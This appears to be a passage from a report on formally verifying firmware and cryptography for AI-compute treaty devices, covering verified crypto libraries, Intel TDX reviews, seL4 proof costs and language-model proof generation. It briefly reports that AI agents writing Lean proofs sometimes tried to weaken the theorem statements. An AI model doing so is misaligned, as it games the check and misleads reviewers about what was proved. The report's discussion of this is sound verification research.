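The two "native" libraries are open-source projects that AWS helped to found. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* (Kostic and Chapman, 2026) reports 191 proofs for the C code of ML-KEM and 193 for ML-DSA, all done with the model checker CBMC. These proofs establish that the C code is memory-safe and free of integer overflow, but not that it computes the right answer. The correctness proofs, 36 for ML-KEM and 27 for ML-DSA, cover only the assembly. The developers keep the C and assembly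 specifications consistent by hand, so there is no proof that the whole algorithm meets the standard.

Apple and Microsoft each prove the whole algorithm. Apple translates its C code into a simpler language called Cryptol, checks automatically that the two agree, and then proves in Isabelle that the Cryptol version matches the standard. It separately proves that each assembly routine does the same as the C routine it replaces. The proof took more than 50,000 steps. One of the tools cannot handle every message length in ML-DSA, so Apple relies on ordinary tests for the others. Apple also trusts the C compiler.

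Ho and colleagues use Aeneas to translate SymCrypt's Rust code into Lean, where they prove that the code matches the standard and never halts with a runtime error. AI agents wrote most of the proofs. Lean checks each one, but people still have to read the theorem statements because the agents sometimes tried to weaken them. The proofs do not cover timing leaks, which Microsoft looks for by analysing and testing the compiled programs.

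libcrux, Cryspen's library, shows why these distinctions matter. Bhargavan, who works at Cryspen, says that parts of it have no proof yet. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code. A treaty would therefore have to state which functions need which proofs. Requiring a "verified library" would not be enough.

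### Speed against unverified code

Proofs do not slow the code down, because they are not part of the program that runs. They can make it faster by letting developers use risky optimisations without fear of introducing subtle errors. According to Amazon Science, ML-KEM in AWS-LC became 2.0 to 2.4 times as fast after the library switched from the standard C version to mlkem-native.

Ho and colleagues compared their Rust code with Microsoft's own unverified C on an Intel server processor:

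| Operation | Speed of the verified Rust compared with SymCrypt's C |
|---|---|
| SHA-3 hashing | 8% faster |
| SHA-2 hashing | About 20% to 40% slower |
| AES-GCM encryption | About 11% slower |
| ML-KEM key exchange | 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast |
| ML-DSA signing | About the same |
| ML-DSA signature checking | 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast |

On the same machine, Formosa's ML-KEM was two to three times as fast as the C code for most operations. HACL* was more than 40% slower at SHA-3, and its FrodoKEM, a more conservative alternative to ML-KEM, took about 12 times as long as an unverified version. Speed therefore depends more on the choice of library than on whether it has a proof.

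A treaty device might check a few update signatures a year and sign a few claims a day, so even the slowest of these libraries would probably be fast enough. Its designers could choose the simplest verified version over the hand-tuned ones, except for encrypting the links between chips, where speed matters more.

### One hash and one signature scheme

General-purpose libraries are large because they have to work with many other systems. A treaty device communicates mainly with devices and inspectors that follow the same agreement, so the parties can choose one algorithm for each task and remove the rest.

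The figures from Ho and colleagues give an idea of the savings. The specification column counts only the Lean version of each standard, which is the part reviewers must compare with the official text.

| Component | Specification (lines) | Rust code (lines) | Lean statements and proofs about the code (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 | 140 | 1,741 | 14,555 |
| ML-DSA | 500 | 3,352 | 47,433 |
| ML-KEM | 308 | 2,349 | 36,352 |
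| AES-GCM | 205 | 3,194 | 31,575 |
| Total | 1,153 | 10,636 | 129,915 |

ML-DSA uses SHA-3 internally, so if the parties also use SHA-3 to hash firmware and logs, a device that only checks and signs messages needs about 5,100 lines of code and 640 lines of specification. Using the older SHA-2 for those hashes would add 1,297 lines of code and 224 of specification. Supporting only one processor would remove some code, because these figures include code for several processors.

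The specification is about a ninth as long as the code. For seL4 the proportion was nearly two-thirds, so a correctness proof saves reviewers much more reading in this case. Ho and colleagues keep their Lean specification as close as possible to the detailed pseudocode in NIST's documents, often line by line. They also run it on official test cases and prove facts about it, such as that decryption reverses encryption. Reviewers would still have to read the theorem statements for the library's public functions and trust the tools that translate Rust into Lean.

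Boot code can be smaller still, because it only checks signatures. Becker (2025), a developer of the two "native" libraries, said in a discussion about adding ML-DSA to Linux that a short, purpose-built patch might be fine if the kernel would never need to create keys or signatures. Checking a signature also involves no secrets, so the code for it does not need a timing proof.

States may still refuse to share one set of algorithms. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are American standards and belong to CNSA 2.0, the National Security Agency's list of algorithms for US national-security systems. China has its own standards, including SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. After Dual_EC_DRBG, Chinese officials could reasonably hesitate to protect a treaty with algorithms from an American agency, and American officials would have similar doubts about Chinese algorithms. Domestic rules may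 also require national algorithms in sensitive equipment.

Each government could sign firmware updates with its own signature scheme, and the device would check each signature using that scheme. If one scheme turned out to be weak, an attacker could forge only the approvals of governments that use it, which would not be enough to approve an update if other governments also had to sign. However, if every signature covers the same hash and someone finds two firmware images with that hash, all the approvals for one image would also be valid for the other. Hashing each image with both SHA-3 and SM3 would protect against a weakness in either.

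Each extra algorithm would probably add one or two thousand lines of code, or more for a complex signature scheme, and several hundred lines of specification. Ho and colleagues say that an AI agent now takes about a week to formalise, implement and verify another algorithm, followed by a few days of human review. The parties might well accept the extra code and work to avoid an argument over whose mathematics to trust. They could also require both an ML-DSA signature and an older elliptic-curve one, which would protect the device if researchers broke ML-DSA but would need still more code.

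### Small processors and hardware accelerators

Most of the fastest verified code is for large 64-bit processors. s2n-bignum and the current SymCrypt proofs cover only x86 and Arm. mlkem-native has tuned code for 64-bit RISC-V, but without proofs. Its tuned code for small 32-bit Arm chips is experimental and off by default.

Portable C is the more practical choice for a guarantee processor. VRASED shows that part of HACL* can run on a microcontroller with about 64 kilobytes of memory. Post-quantum keys are larger than elliptic-curve keys but would fit on such a chip. AWS lists the private key for the middle version of ML-KEM at 2,400 bytes. mlkem-native's portable C has proofs of memory safety, and Apple's portable C also has a proof of correctness.

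Moving portable code to an unusual processor can introduce bugs and timing leaks. *Verified Low-Level Programming Embedded in F\** (2017) noted that HACL* needed a separate library for some multiplications on 32-bit machines. Bhargavan reports that the bugs users found were usually in such platform-specific code, on processors that the project did not test. The compiler can also introduce a timing leak into C code that had none. CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, can compile HACL* and would remove most doubts about wrong results, but the parties would still need to check the machine code for timing leaks.

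Software is too slow for link encryption. In Ho and colleagues' tests, the server processor encrypted a 16-kilobyte message in 17.8 microseconds, including the key exchange. That is about 7 gigabits a second, while Petrie and Aarne want at least 800 gigabits a second for a device in the network card. A dedicated circuit would have to encrypt the link, and proofs about software assume that such circuits are correct. SymCrypt's proofs, for example, assume that the processor's AES instructions carry out each step of AES as the standard defines it.

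Companies can also prove circuit designs correct. Apple began doing this in 2019 for the part of its chips that performs elliptic-curve operations. The finished chip may differ from the proved design, so the guarantee processor could spot-check the circuit, as it would the AI chip, by encrypting a random sample of the same data with verified software and comparing the results. This would catch a circuit that often encrypted data wrongly, but not one that leaked the key by another route or misbehaved only after a secret signal.

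Voltage attacks are outside the s2n-bignum proofs, and so are leaks through power use, so the device would still depend on its enclosure.

Random numbers are the hardest part to check, because there is no correct output to compare them with. Galois' *Proving Amazon's s2n correct* describes proofs for a generator that expands a short random seed into a long stream of numbers. The proofs show that the expansion follows its specification, but not that the seed was unpredictable. A manufacturer that knew the seeds could work out every key generated from them. To prevent this, each party could supply a secret random value when the device is set up, and the device could hash these values together with its own. The seed would then be unpredictable as long as at least one party kept its value secret and the device hashed the values correctly.

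## Trials and effort studies: what proving firmware costs

Most programs with full correctness proofs, such as seL4 and HACL*, came from teams that planned the proof and the code together. A chip company that agreed to supply a guarantee processor would more likely start from its existing firmware. In 2026, researchers from Intel and two universities published a trial of how well automatic tools work on such firmware.

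### Intel's TDX Module

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) technology protects a virtual machine from the hypervisor and other software on the same computer. Its central firmware, the TDX Module, runs in a processor mode with more privileges than the hypervisor. The hypervisor still manages the virtual machines but has to send its requests to the module. The module also produces attestation reports for the virtual machines.

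Intel's TDX module offers 77 functions to the hypervisor and 31 to the virtual machines. Any of them may receive hostile input, so the module has to check each request before acting on it. A guarantee processor would be in much the same position, because the owner of the AI chip could send it any request. Intel has published the module's source code, so outsiders can study it. Google and Microsoft had already found flaws in TDX through reviews that took a lot of manual work.

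In *A Case Study in Firmware Verification*, Beyer, Chien and colleagues examined how much of this checking automatic tools could take over. They selected 22 of the 108 functions, covering each type of function and each stage in the life of the module and its virtual machines. From Intel's unmodified production code they extracted 418 tasks, each a single C file with one question for a tool to answer. The study took 10 to 12 person-months.

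### How a verification task works

One of the functions sets up a virtual machine's private encryption key. The hypervisor passes it the address of a page that describes the machine, and certain bits of that address must be zero. A task can be to check whether the function always returns the right error code when one of those bits is not zero.

To pose the question, the team wrote a proof harness, a short program that surrounds the function:

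1. The harness creates the registers and tables that the function uses and lets them hold any values, within some general constraints. For example, the memory regions listed in a table must not overlap.
2. It assumes the condition in question, here that at least one of the forbidden bits is set.
3. It calls Intel's function.
4. It asserts that the function returned the required error code.
5. It checks that the general constraints still hold, then cleans up.

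If a tool shows that no run can violate the assertion, the function rejects every bad address of this kind, including those no tester would think to try.

Ordinary verification tools do not model Intel's special instructions, so the team replaced each one with a stand-in that can return any value and change any data the instruction can write. A proof that holds for the stand-in also holds for the real instruction. A stand-in sometimes causes a false alarm, and someone then has to model the instruction more precisely, but the first rough versions were enough for most of the properties.

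The constraints need more care, because the proof does not cover any state that they exclude but the real module can reach. The last step of the harness reduces this risk by checking that each function preserves the constraints it relied on. But the trial left out 86 functions, and any of them could break a constraint that the 22 functions in the trial depend on.

### Why the tools failed on firmware

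Between them, the six tools solved 245 of the 418 tasks, or 59%. KLEE, which explores a program's paths using symbols in place of concrete inputs, solved 237, and the model checker CBMC solved 117. CPAchecker, UAutomizer and Mopsa solved none, although each had won the previous year's verification competition overall or placed first or second in one of its categories. The tools solved 16 of the 18 tasks for the function that sets up keys, but only 5 of 10 for the one that creates attestation reports and 5 of 25 for the one that reclaims memory.

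This is not a proof of 59% of the firmware, because some tasks only check whether the function can finish with a particular status code, and a tool solves those by finding a single run that does. The tasks also leave out information flow and interactions between virtual machines running at the same time, which Beyer and colleagues considered beyond the ready-to-use tools. A treaty device would need proofs of those properties if an untrusted program shared its processor.

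Many of the failures happened before analysis began. A union in C lets a program write bits as one type and read them back as another. Firmware uses unions heavily because the hardware has few registers and each serves many purposes. Intel's code nests them several levels deep, often without names. UAutomizer could not parse these nested unions and failed on every task, and CPAchecker failed to parse 141 tasks.

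Firmware code also specifies where the compiler must place each field of a data structure in memory, so that the hardware can find it. CBMC, CPAchecker and UAutomizer do not handle these layout specifications correctly. A crash reveals the problem, but a tool that keeps running with the wrong layout may report a proof about a program that differs from the one on the chip. *From Benchmarks to Proofs* (Huang, 2026), Intel's account of the work, mentions new test programs designed to catch such silent errors. A treaty body would want its tools to pass tests like these before it accepted their results.

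The third obstacle was standard functions such as `memcpy`, which copies a block of memory. Verification tools normally replace `memcpy` with a simplified model. But firmware runs without an operating system or standard library, so Intel wrote its own version, partly in assembly, and the tools did not recognise it.

Small changes in the harness had a large effect. The tools solved 41 tasks when it filled data structures with arbitrary values one byte at a time, 2 when it filled them field by field, and 245 when it used each tool's built-in command for the whole structure. In another case, removing code irrelevant to the question turned a task that no tool could solve in an hour into one that took seconds. The 59% therefore probably reflects the state of the tools in 2025 more than how much of this firmware people could eventually prove.

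A parallel project by Intel and Princeton University supports this. Setting up a virtual machine takes several calls in a fixed order, and checking each function alone cannot show that the whole sequence ends in a valid state. The researchers first proved a short summary of what must hold before each function is called and what will hold afterwards. They then checked each sequence using the summaries in place of the code. Huang reports that this worked for all 8 sequences they tried, which involved 25 functions. Without the summaries, every check exceeded the two-hour limit.

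### Changing the code to suit the proof

The seL4 team could change its kernel whenever a proof became too difficult, and it considered this freedom important to its productivity. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that the first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable model. About half of these fixed bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. The second stage led to another 54 changes, made to the C code solely for the proof.

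Beyer and colleagues had no such freedom, and they also tried to verify much less about the code. Their trial suggests that about one person-year of work can produce useful checks of how existing firmware handles bad requests. It gives little reason to expect a full correctness proof of such firmware with similar effort.

For the trusted part of a treaty device, rewriting the code is probably the better choice. Designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years, about a tenth of the combined effort for the kernel and its first proof. Writing a new version of the trusted code without nested unions or custom assembly would take little effort compared with the proof. AWS made a similar choice when it moved the isolation part of its hypervisor into a new, smaller program.

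### The cost of the seL4 proof

Klein estimates in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that verifying seL4 took around 25 person-years, including exploratory work and models that the team abandoned. About 12 of these went into the kernel proof. Most of the rest went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, such as a precise model of C's memory.

The 2014 paper gives a slightly lower total for the correctness proof, 20.5 person-years, and lists the later proofs separately:

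| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract specification and executable model | 0.5 |
| Proof that the model matches the specification | 8 |
| Proof that the C code matches the model | 3 |
| Proof of the shortcut for common messages | 0.4 |
| Integrity and confidentiality proofs | 4.1 |
| Proof that the machine code matches the C code | 2 |
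| capDL description of the kernel and its proof | 2 |

The proof work took about 29 person-years in total. The abstract specification took four person-months, while the proof that the model matched it took eight person-years. The team spent 80% of those eight person-years on invariants, the statements that every kernel operation has to preserve. Connecting the model to the C code took less effort because it needed few new invariants.

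The integrity proof took only 7.4 person-months. The team proved integrity for the abstract specification, and the refinement proof extended the result to the C code. Klein and colleagues estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken roughly ten times as much effort. Parties that already had a correctness proof could therefore add further guarantees with moderate effort.

A second kernel would take less effort than the first. Klein estimated that the same team could verify a similar one in 8 to 10 person-years, and the 2014 paper reduces this to 6, or 8 including the kernel's development. Estimates in dollars are less reliable. Klein gives about $700 a line for the whole effort, while the 2014 paper gives $362 a line for only slightly fewer person-years, so the two figures must be based on different labour rates or ways of counting lines. Both are below the $1,000 a line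 often quoted for the second-highest level of Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products. Klein admits that this comparison is not entirely fair, because certification covers different work.

A treaty device that used seL4 would not need a new kernel proof unless it needed a new configuration, but it would need proofs for the trusted programs that run on the kernel. Klein describes a comparable system, a switch that connects one terminal to either of two secret networks and must never let information pass between them. It runs copies of Linux, each about a million lines, for networking, but the only trusted program above the kernel is about 2,000 lines of C. At the kernel's rate of 12 person-years for 8,700 lines, proving a program of that size would take about three person-years. This estimate is crude, though Klein expects ordinary programs to be easier to prove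 than a microkernel, whose parts depend heavily on one another.

Petrie and Aarne's estimates for writing the guarantee processor's software add up to 28 person-years. Klein, Andronick and colleagues estimate in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that fully verified software costs about five times as much as good ordinary engineering. At that ratio, writing and proving all of the software would take about 140 person-years. Governments could fund that, but would hardly want to do so again after a major revision.

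### How proofs grow with the specification

The seL4 team also looked for ways to predict such costs. In one study, they compared the length of each kernel function's specification with the length of its C code and found that the two grow roughly in proportion. A standard method that measures software by the features in its user manual predicted code size poorly. If the same is true of treaty firmware, negotiators would need at least a draft specification to estimate its cost, because a list of features would not be enough.

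Another study found that effort grows in proportion to the number of lines of proof. A third looked at individual lemmas, the intermediate statements that make up a proof. It measured a lemma's size, *s*, by the number of different definitions needed to state it, and found that the length of its proof grows roughly with the square of that number:

proof length ≈ *a* · *s*²

Here *a* is a constant that differs widely from project to project. Proving a lemma that depends on 400 definitions would take about 160,000*a* lines. If the designers could divide the firmware so that two lemmas with 200 definitions each could replace it, the two proofs together would take about 80,000*a* lines. This favours a device whose counter and signer depend little on each other. The reduction disappears if the treaty guarantee can only be stated by describing both parts at once.

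Klein and colleagues caution that they have found patterns in finished proofs but cannot yet forecast new ones. The pattern for lemmas is often much weaker unless one ignores definitions that appear in the statement but turn out to be unnecessary for the proof. A wider study of about 200 Isabelle projects found a good fit in only about 50, although software proofs were prominent among those. The three studies also measured different things, so they do not establish that doubling an entire specification would quadruple the effort.

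### Keeping the proof up to date

A proof covers one version of the code. The seL4 team reruns all its proofs automatically after every change, which identifies the parts that no longer hold, and people then have to repair them. The 2014 paper gives several examples of the cost:

| Change to seL4 | Time to build | Time to restore the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2 to 3 days |
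| New call that combines a short series of existing calls | 1 day | Under a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions for replying to messages | – | About 1 person-year |

Adding reply permissions changed less than 5% of the code but took 17% as much effort as the original proof. The kernel had previously created and deleted permissions only under carefully controlled conditions, but now it had to do both while passing ordinary messages. This made some of the invariants about permissions false, so the team had to change them and prove the new versions for every operation in the kernel. The number of changed lines is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to prove an update to treaty firmware.

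By the time *Provably Trustworthy Systems* appeared, the project had more than 600,000 lines of proof for a kernel of about 10,000 lines. The team has to update the proof to cover new features and new processors. But it no longer has to fix ordinary coding errors in the verified parts, and such errors are a common reason for changing other software.

For a treaty, the worst case would be an urgent repair that affected many invariants. The parties would have to choose between running firmware with a known flaw for months and installing a version without a complete proof. They could reduce the risk by freezing the kernel early and placing anything likely to change outside it. They could also agree in advance how many extra signatures an unproved emergency update would need.

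### Proofs written by language models

Much of the maintenance work is writing proof scripts, and language models may soon do a large part of it. A wrong suggestion does little harm because the proof checker rejects it. Early results were modest. GPT-4 proved 27% of a sample of 340 seL4 theorems, and models from 2024 proved 38% in a test on FSCQ, a file system verified in Rocq.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, trained small language models on existing seL4 proofs. Given what remains to be proved, the model proposes the next step and Isabelle tries it. Other tools repair steps that nearly work and discard any branch of the search for which they find a counterexample. If the search gets stuck, Isabelle's standard automatic prover, Sledgehammer, attempts the remaining goals.

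The best version proved 77.6% of about 2,800 seL4 theorems, while Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. However, most of the theorems it proved had short human proofs. These made up only 36.2% of the human proof lines in the test, and its success rate fell to about 20% for theorems whose human proofs had more than 10 lines. The seL4 project supplied all the theorem statements.

He and colleagues also estimate that their system would save 71.1% of an expert's effort if people wrote the beginning of each proof and the system finished it. This figure is hard to interpret. They simulated the expert by copying the opening lines of the real proof, which a person starting from nothing would not know. The printed formula also weights each theorem by the share the expert wrote, when a measure of savings should use the share the system wrote.

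Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, tested a model with 7 billion parameters that writes a whole proof at once and explains each step in English. With up to 256 attempts at each theorem, it proved 341 of 660 (51.7%) from files that the seL4 project lists as important. It did worse on the proof that connects the kernel to its C code, proving 13 of 46 theorems. People again supplied the statements, along with the definitions and lemmas that the original human proof had used. In one group of 105 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with these definitions and lemmas and 24 without them.

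A model this small can run on a government's own computers. That would suit states that want to prove properties of their firmware without sending it to a foreign AI company.

Other experiments use Verus, a tool for Rust programs in which developers write the proof alongside the code and an automatic solver checks it. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested models on proofs for systems software. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 50% of the tasks with a general-purpose coding agent and 56% with an agent designed for this work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 87% and 92%, so the choice of model made more difference than the choice of agent did for GPT-5.

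*KVerus* (2026) tested its system on benchmarks and on the memory-management code of Asterinas, an operating system under development. In Asterinas, the system wrote 1,387 lines of proof, 21% of the project's proof code, and verified 23 functions that had lacked proofs. On other tests that required working across a whole code base, it succeeded 51% of the time, and people still had to review the results.

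These experiments probably understate what current models can do, since several of them used small or older models. But the systems tested on seL4 learned from thousands of neighbouring proofs about the same kernel, and people had already worked out which lemmas to prove. A new treaty device would lack both advantages. Finding and maintaining the right invariants took a large part of the original seL4 effort, and a model that can prove a given lemma may still be unable to find the one that the overall proof needs.

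Microsoft's work on SymCrypt in Lean goes further, because there the AI agents also helped to write the formal specifications, which people then reviewed.

### What the proof checker cannot decide

A proof is no less reliable because an AI system or a rival government wrote it. *PROMISE* (2026), another experiment on seL4 theorems, counts only proofs that Isabelle can replay from start to finish. A treaty body could apply the same test. It would also have to search each proof for added assumptions and for placeholder commands, which tell Isabelle to accept a statement without proof. An AI system that makes millions of attempts might also trigger a bug in the checker by chance, so it would be sensible for governments to use more than one checker.

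Making software easier to prove does not reduce the work of reading specifications. It may add to that work, because developers can then prove more software, and each new piece needs its own specification.

Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10^26 operations. A specification might require the counter to increase with every operation, reset to zero when the owner starts a new run, and trigger a report whenever it exceeds the limit. An AI system could prove in minutes that the firmware does all this. But the owner could train a model for 9 × 10^25 operations, save it, declare a new run and continue from the saved copy for another 9 × 10^25. The finished model would have used almost twice the permitted amount without triggering a report. Isabelle would accept the proof because the firmware meets the specification. Only someone who compared the specification with the treaty's purpose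 would notice that it defines a run badly.

The same difficulty arose in the TDX trial. Beyer and colleagues derived their properties from Intel's written description of the module, and had to use their judgement where that description was ambiguous or incomplete. They worked with Intel, so a wrong guess would have been easy to correct, but rival governments might each prefer the reading that favoured their side.

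Proofs that take little labor can help reviewers test a specification, though. Reviewers could ask for a proof that no model receives more than 10^26 operations in total, counting all the runs that contributed to it. The attempt would fail for the specification above and lead them to the saved copy. When each such check takes person-months, a project can attempt only a few, but if an AI system can attempt one overnight, each government could propose dozens.

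Governments could also write formal versions of the treaty text separately and ask an AI system to prove them equivalent. A failed proof would often point to a clause that the two sides had understood differently, ideally before either had installed a device. The comparison would not reveal a mistake that both sides had made. For example, if both had copied the word "run" from the treaty without considering saved models, the two versions would still agree.

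## Security reviews and defect reports: what proofs and audits missed

Governments that cannot prove all of a device's firmware correct will have to read the rest. Three teams of specialists have already reviewed the code of Intel's TDX Module, the firmware that Beyer and colleagues used in their trial of automatic tools.

### Three reviews of the TDX Module

*Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes a nine-month review of version 1.0 by engineers from Google Cloud and Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws. Intel gave them design documents and the source code of the module and its loaders, and answered their questions in regular meetings. The engineers considered 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed 10 security problems. The most serious was in start-up code that mishandled interrupts as it gave up its privileges,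 which could have let untrusted code compromise every protected virtual machine. Problems in the module itself included an off-by-one error, a loop with the wrong limit and a mistake in error handling. Intel fixed the coding errors before release.

Microsoft reviewed version 1.5 of the TDX module with Intel's help. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes four months of work, ending with two weeks together on site. The Microsoft team built an emulator called Cornelius, which runs the module on an ordinary Windows computer and can check chosen security properties while the module runs. The reviewers examined 29 lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three defeated TDX's main purpose, protecting virtual machines, either by allowing forged attestation or by giving an attacker control of the whole module.

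Google returned to the module in 2025. For *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) had a server that could run TDX, so they could test suspected flaws on the real firmware. They found one vulnerability that let a malicious hypervisor take over a protected virtual machine and four that leaked the module's own memory. Intel (2026) confirmed all five in a security advisory, which also lists a sixth flaw found by Intel's staff. In *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, Valamehr (2026) gives Intel's account of the review and counts another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements.

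| | Aktas and colleagues | Hania and colleagues | Swidowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named authors | 5 from Google | 3 from Microsoft, 2 from Intel | 5 from Google |
| Duration | 9 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| Version | 1.0, before release | 1.5 | 1.5, in production |
| Way to run the code | None | Emulator | TDX server |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Lesser results | 5 extra protections | 15 recommendations | 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggestions |

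The three reviews found 21 vulnerabilities in 18 months. The count fell each time, but the later reviews were shorter and focused on newer code, so the trend is poor evidence that few flaws remain. The teams also had advantages that a rival government would lack, since Intel wanted them to succeed and its engineers explained anything unclear.

### Flaws that came with live migration

Version 1.5 of the TDX module added 34,862 lines of code to version 1.0, of which 8,034 define data fields, processor settings and tables. The additions are more than three times as long as the verified code of seL4. Much of the new code supports live migration, which moves a running virtual machine from one server to another. An ordinary hypervisor copies the machine's memory. Under TDX, the hypervisor must not see that memory, so the module has to encrypt it, and a separate trusted virtual machine has to agree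 on keys with its counterpart at the destination.

Four of Microsoft's six vulnerabilities were in this feature. One was a circular dependency in the design. The helper machine that manages the keys could be trusted only if the attestation data was genuine, but during a migration only the helper protected that data. The flaw also affected virtual machines whose owners had never allowed migration. A proof that the code matched this design would have succeeded, and only an attempt to prove that a device can never issue a false attestation would have exposed the error.

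At least two of the five vulnerabilities Google found in 2026 were also in live migration, including the most serious. In that one, the module checked a security setting while importing a virtual machine and relied on the result later, but a hypervisor could change the setting in between. Intel had added a check on imported machines as part of its response to Microsoft's findings. It is unclear whether the flaw Google found was already in the code that Microsoft read.

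Google had never switched on live migration in production, so this flaw did not expose its customers. But an unused feature can still add risk, because its code remains in the module and an attacker may be able to call it. Swidowski and colleagues recommend switches that turn features off for a whole machine, with attestation showing which ones are off. The makers of a treaty device could go further and leave such features out. After Microsoft's review, Intel similarly disabled a function for reconnecting helper machines instead of repairing it.

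Repairs also took time. Google did its review in the second and third quarters of 2025, Intel released updates between September and December, and the public learned the details in February 2026. Cloud companies need several months to test new versions of such privileged firmware. A treaty device would probably take at least as long to repair, because several governments would have to approve each update.

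### What the reviewers could not read

All three reviews depended on a program called MCHECK, but none examined its source code. MCHECK runs before TDX starts and checks that the machine is configured safely. Intel delivers it in encrypted form with the processor's microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. A flaw in MCHECK could undermine everything that loads after it, even a module with no mistakes.

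Google's first team also lacked the microcode, detailed hardware documentation and a machine for testing. Aktas and colleagues acknowledge that "some aspects of the review are based on trust". A cloud company can accept this because it already buys Intel's processors and has contracts with Intel, but a government checking a rival's equipment could not. This is a good reason to design the guarantee processor so that its makers can publish everything in it.

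The 2026 review also found that if an operator updates the microcode on a running server, new attestation reports do not show the change until the program that signs them restarts. The virtual machine receives no notice that it should request a fresh report. A treaty inspector could address this by requiring the device to restart before it produces a report.

### Which of the five flaws a proof would have prevented

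Swidowski and colleagues spent considerable time looking for memory errors because Intel wrote the module in C. They recommend a memory-safe language such as Rust, which they say would have prevented several of the vulnerabilities and bugs they found. They consider formal verification of C problematic. The seL4 kernel's C code is a counterexample, although its developers could write it to suit the proof.

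In one of the five vulnerabilities, a subtraction went below zero and the module read beyond the end of a buffer. Either Rust or a proof of memory safety would have prevented this ordinary memory error.

Ruling out the flaw in imported settings requires a stronger proof. Each of the two functions involved might meet its own specification, and the danger appears only when one runs partway through the other. The proof would have to show that no sequence of calls lets the hypervisor read a protected machine's memory. The seL4 security theorems cover such sequences.

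The other three vulnerabilities came from speculative execution. To save time, a processor often predicts which way a branch will go and starts running the code there. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces in its cache that an attacker can measure. For example, even if a program correctly checks that an index is within an array before using it, the processor may predict that the check will succeed and briefly use an index that is out of bounds.

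Most software proofs would miss this problem because they model a processor that completes one instruction before it starts the next. Rust would probably have prevented one of the three leaks, because Intel classes it as the use of an uninitialised variable, which ordinary Rust code does not allow. Intel's remedy is to insert a barrier instruction wherever someone finds an exploitable pattern. A simpler processor that does not run ahead in this way would avoid the problem, but it would be slower, which conflicts with Petrie and Aarne's wish for a guarantee processor that can repeat some of the AI chip's work.

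The Google team found a different kind of mistake by comparing the old and new source code. Each short piece of assembly inside a C program includes a list of the registers it changes. If the list omits a register, the compiler may assume that the register still holds its old value and produce incorrect machine code. Several of Intel's lists were incomplete. Depending on the compiler and its settings, source with an incomplete list can work in one build and fail in another. A proof about the C source would normally assume that these lists are correct, but a proof about the finished machine code, like those for Amazon's s2n-bignum, does not depend on them.

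The team also tried Frama-C, a tool for proving properties of C programs. It reported several memory errors, but all were false alarms because it handled the module's unions incorrectly. Beyer and colleagues had similar trouble with unions in their trial.

### What Gemini contributed

AI tools helped find three of the five vulnerabilities. The Google team asked the company's language model, Gemini, to look for speculative leaks in 97 of the module's functions and handlers. For each one, they supplied the relevant code and the matching part of the specification. A second, faster model summarised the results. The search took about five hours and produced around 200 reports.

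Almost half were duplicates. Many of the rest were wrong, often because Gemini misunderstood which memory was secret or overlooked a limit built into a data structure. After about three days of sorting, the team had 16 plausible leaks:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Intel had already fixed it | 9 |
| New, and Intel agreed that it affected security | 5 |
| Exploitable only on a different kind of processor | 2 |

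Intel traced the five new leaks to three underlying flaws. Only about one report in 40 was both correct and new, but the work took a week, and its results compare well with those from the rest of the five-month review. Gemini also reported nine leaks that Intel had already fixed, which is encouraging because it shows that Gemini could identify real leaks.

Gemini was less helpful with memory corruption and logic errors. Its reports looked convincing but contained human-like mistakes, so they were slow to check. It sometimes overlooked a bounds check on the line just before an array access. It also tended to stick to its first answer, and the team got better results by giving each report to a fresh session and asking whether the report was correct.

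The module's size was another obstacle. Its source code is about 2 megabytes, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model they used, could read at once, even without the specification. If seL4's 10,000 verified lines average 40 characters, they would take up about a fifth of what the model could read, leaving room for their specification and a description of the hardware. Small trusted code is therefore easier for both AIs and humans to review.

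Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, so current models would probably do better. But any state that can obtain the firmware could run the same search and keep the results secret. Governments would need to search thoroughly before installing the devices, and again whenever a much better model appeared.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is the classic study of defects in proved software. The researchers examined three programs that keep data consistent across several computers. Each program had machine-checked proofs, but they still found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results.

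The researchers found eleven bugs in the unverified code that connected the proved program to the network, disk and operating system, three in specifications, and two in the verification tools. They found none in the proved protocols.

Connecting code fails so often because it has to make a proof's assumptions true. For example, a proof may assume that each message arrives at most once, but some networks occasionally deliver a message twice. If the connecting code does not remove the duplicate, the proved program receives an input that its proof does not cover. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues built a tool to test the boundary between connecting code and proved programs, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. In a treaty device, similar tests should cover the code that passes measurements from the AI chip to the verified counter.

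### The dispute over libcrux

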